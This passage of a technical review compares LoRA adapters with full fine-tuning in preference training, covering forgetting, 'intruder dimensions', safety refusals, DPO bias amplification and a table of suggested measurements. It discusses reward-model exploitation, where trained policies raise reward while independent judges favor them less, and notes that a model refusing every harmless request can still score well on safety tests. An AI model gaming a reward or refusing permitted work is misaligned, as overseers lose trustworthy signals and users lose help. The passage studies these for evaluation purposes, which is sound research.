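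The theory also predicts that full fine-tuning forgets the old task completely, but only if training runs to convergence. In the linear model, random noise in the new task's inputs slowly erases the old weights. If the noise is a tenth as large as the signal, forgetting takes about 100 times as many steps as learning. Stopping early would then preserve most of the old task without a limit on rank. This fits the finding that gentler full training forgets less.

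LoRA did not give a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman say this is because instruction following depends on fewer directions than reasoning does. But the chat model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, so size could be the cause. Either way, the failure matters for preference training, which developers often apply to chat models.

The experiment excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and its main results don't cover over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could therefore refuse every question about medicines and still score well on harmful requests and solve all its mathematics problems. Each LoRA run also produced ten checkpoints, compared with five for each full run, so LoRA had more chances of a good trade-off.

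*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the methods for both refusal training and DPO, using a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA. It concludes that refusal training through LoRA improves safety with negligible loss of general ability. DPO on safety pairs would test preference training more directly than refusal examples do.

### Structural differences and later training

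LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weights differently, which can matter when a developer trains the model again. Shuttleworth and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to compare each weight matrix's directions before and after training. After full fine-tuning, each of the ten strongest directions almost always closely resembled one in the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none in the original matrix. They call these new directions intruder dimensions.

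A direction counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold. In a 4,096-wide layer, even a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.06 to its closest match, so a very low similarity means the new direction mixes many old ones instead of aligning closely with one. Intruders appeared in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruders.

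Models with more intruders forgot more. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 across RoBERTa runs and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B, while the number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. A high learning rate could cause both the intruders and the forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also changed the intruders directly. They weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

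$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{tuned}}+(c-1)\,\sigma u v^{\top}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the intruder's output and input directions, $\sigma$ is its strength, and $c$ is the share of that strength that remains. On LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, setting $c$ to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore caused part of the forgetting.

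The difference grew when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. But each task added its own intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, and they lost their earlier abilities much faster than the fully fine-tuned model did. This happened at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost the most.

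Preference training is often one stage among several, so this could affect a developer who merges an SFT adapter, then a DPO adapter, then another for a later correction. However, the experiment used a small model and classification tasks, with no preference pairs. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping adapters separate instead of merging them, as Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest, and by testing old abilities after each stage.

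### Exploited rewards and amplified biases

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward-model exploitation as a selection problem. The reward model's score can be written as a response's true value plus an error. If the two are independent and vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average has an expected true value only 1 point above average, and the other point is error. Training for higher scores therefore also selects for larger errors.

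Gernitis's rank-1 runs showed that a low rank doesn't prevent this. In Sun and colleagues' LoRA runs, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence until the divergence reached about 0.16. Win rates began to fall at a divergence of about 0.12 per token. If both figures use the same per-token measure, reward kept rising for a while as judges favored the responses less often.

These experiments don't show whether small updates exploit a reward model less than full ones at the same divergence. Few studies seem to have tested this by varying the trainable fraction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the subject, recommends checking any trained policy with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration tests, which measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

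DPO can exaggerate a bias in its preference data. *BA-DPO* (2026) compared full DPO with a rank-32 LoRA adapter, trained at ten times the learning rate, on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Two measures of the amplified bias reached 0.96 and 0.99 with full DPO, and 0.95 and 0.99 with LoRA. KL divergence was 0.037 with full DPO and 0.038 with LoRA. Each result comes from one seed, but together they suggest that a well-tuned adapter can reproduce the faults of full DPO as well as its benefits.

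### What to measure alongside the win rate

| What to measure | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming and knowledge, before and after training | LoRA often forgets less in supervised training | *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reverses this result by including lower learning rates for full fine-tuning |
| Follow-up questions and other prompts unlike the training data | One-layer DPO trails full DPO on four models, clearly on one | Only 80 follow-up questions, and different $\beta$ on the model with the large gap |
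| Share and number of unsupported claims | LoRA PPO is more accurate than full PPO in Sun and colleagues' test | One published full model, with longer responses |
| Variety among repeated responses | LoRA keeps more variety than full fine-tuning | Supervised programming data and exact text matching |
| Refusal of harmful requests, including jailbreaks | Rank-1 LoRA is about as safe as full fine-tuning on three reasoning models | Supervised refusals, no jailbreaks, and a poor trade-off on a small chat model |
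| Refusal of harmless requests | Xue and Mirzasoleiman's main results don't cover it | Tests with only harmful requests reward a model for refusing everything |
| An independent judge's score as KL divergence grows | LoRA policies can lose win rate while reward rises | No matching full runs |
| Biases present in the preference data | LoRA and full DPO amplify one equally in *BA-DPO* | One small model and one seed |
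| Earlier abilities after each later training stage | Merged LoRA adapters lose them faster in Shuttleworth and colleagues' test | A small classification model and no preference training |
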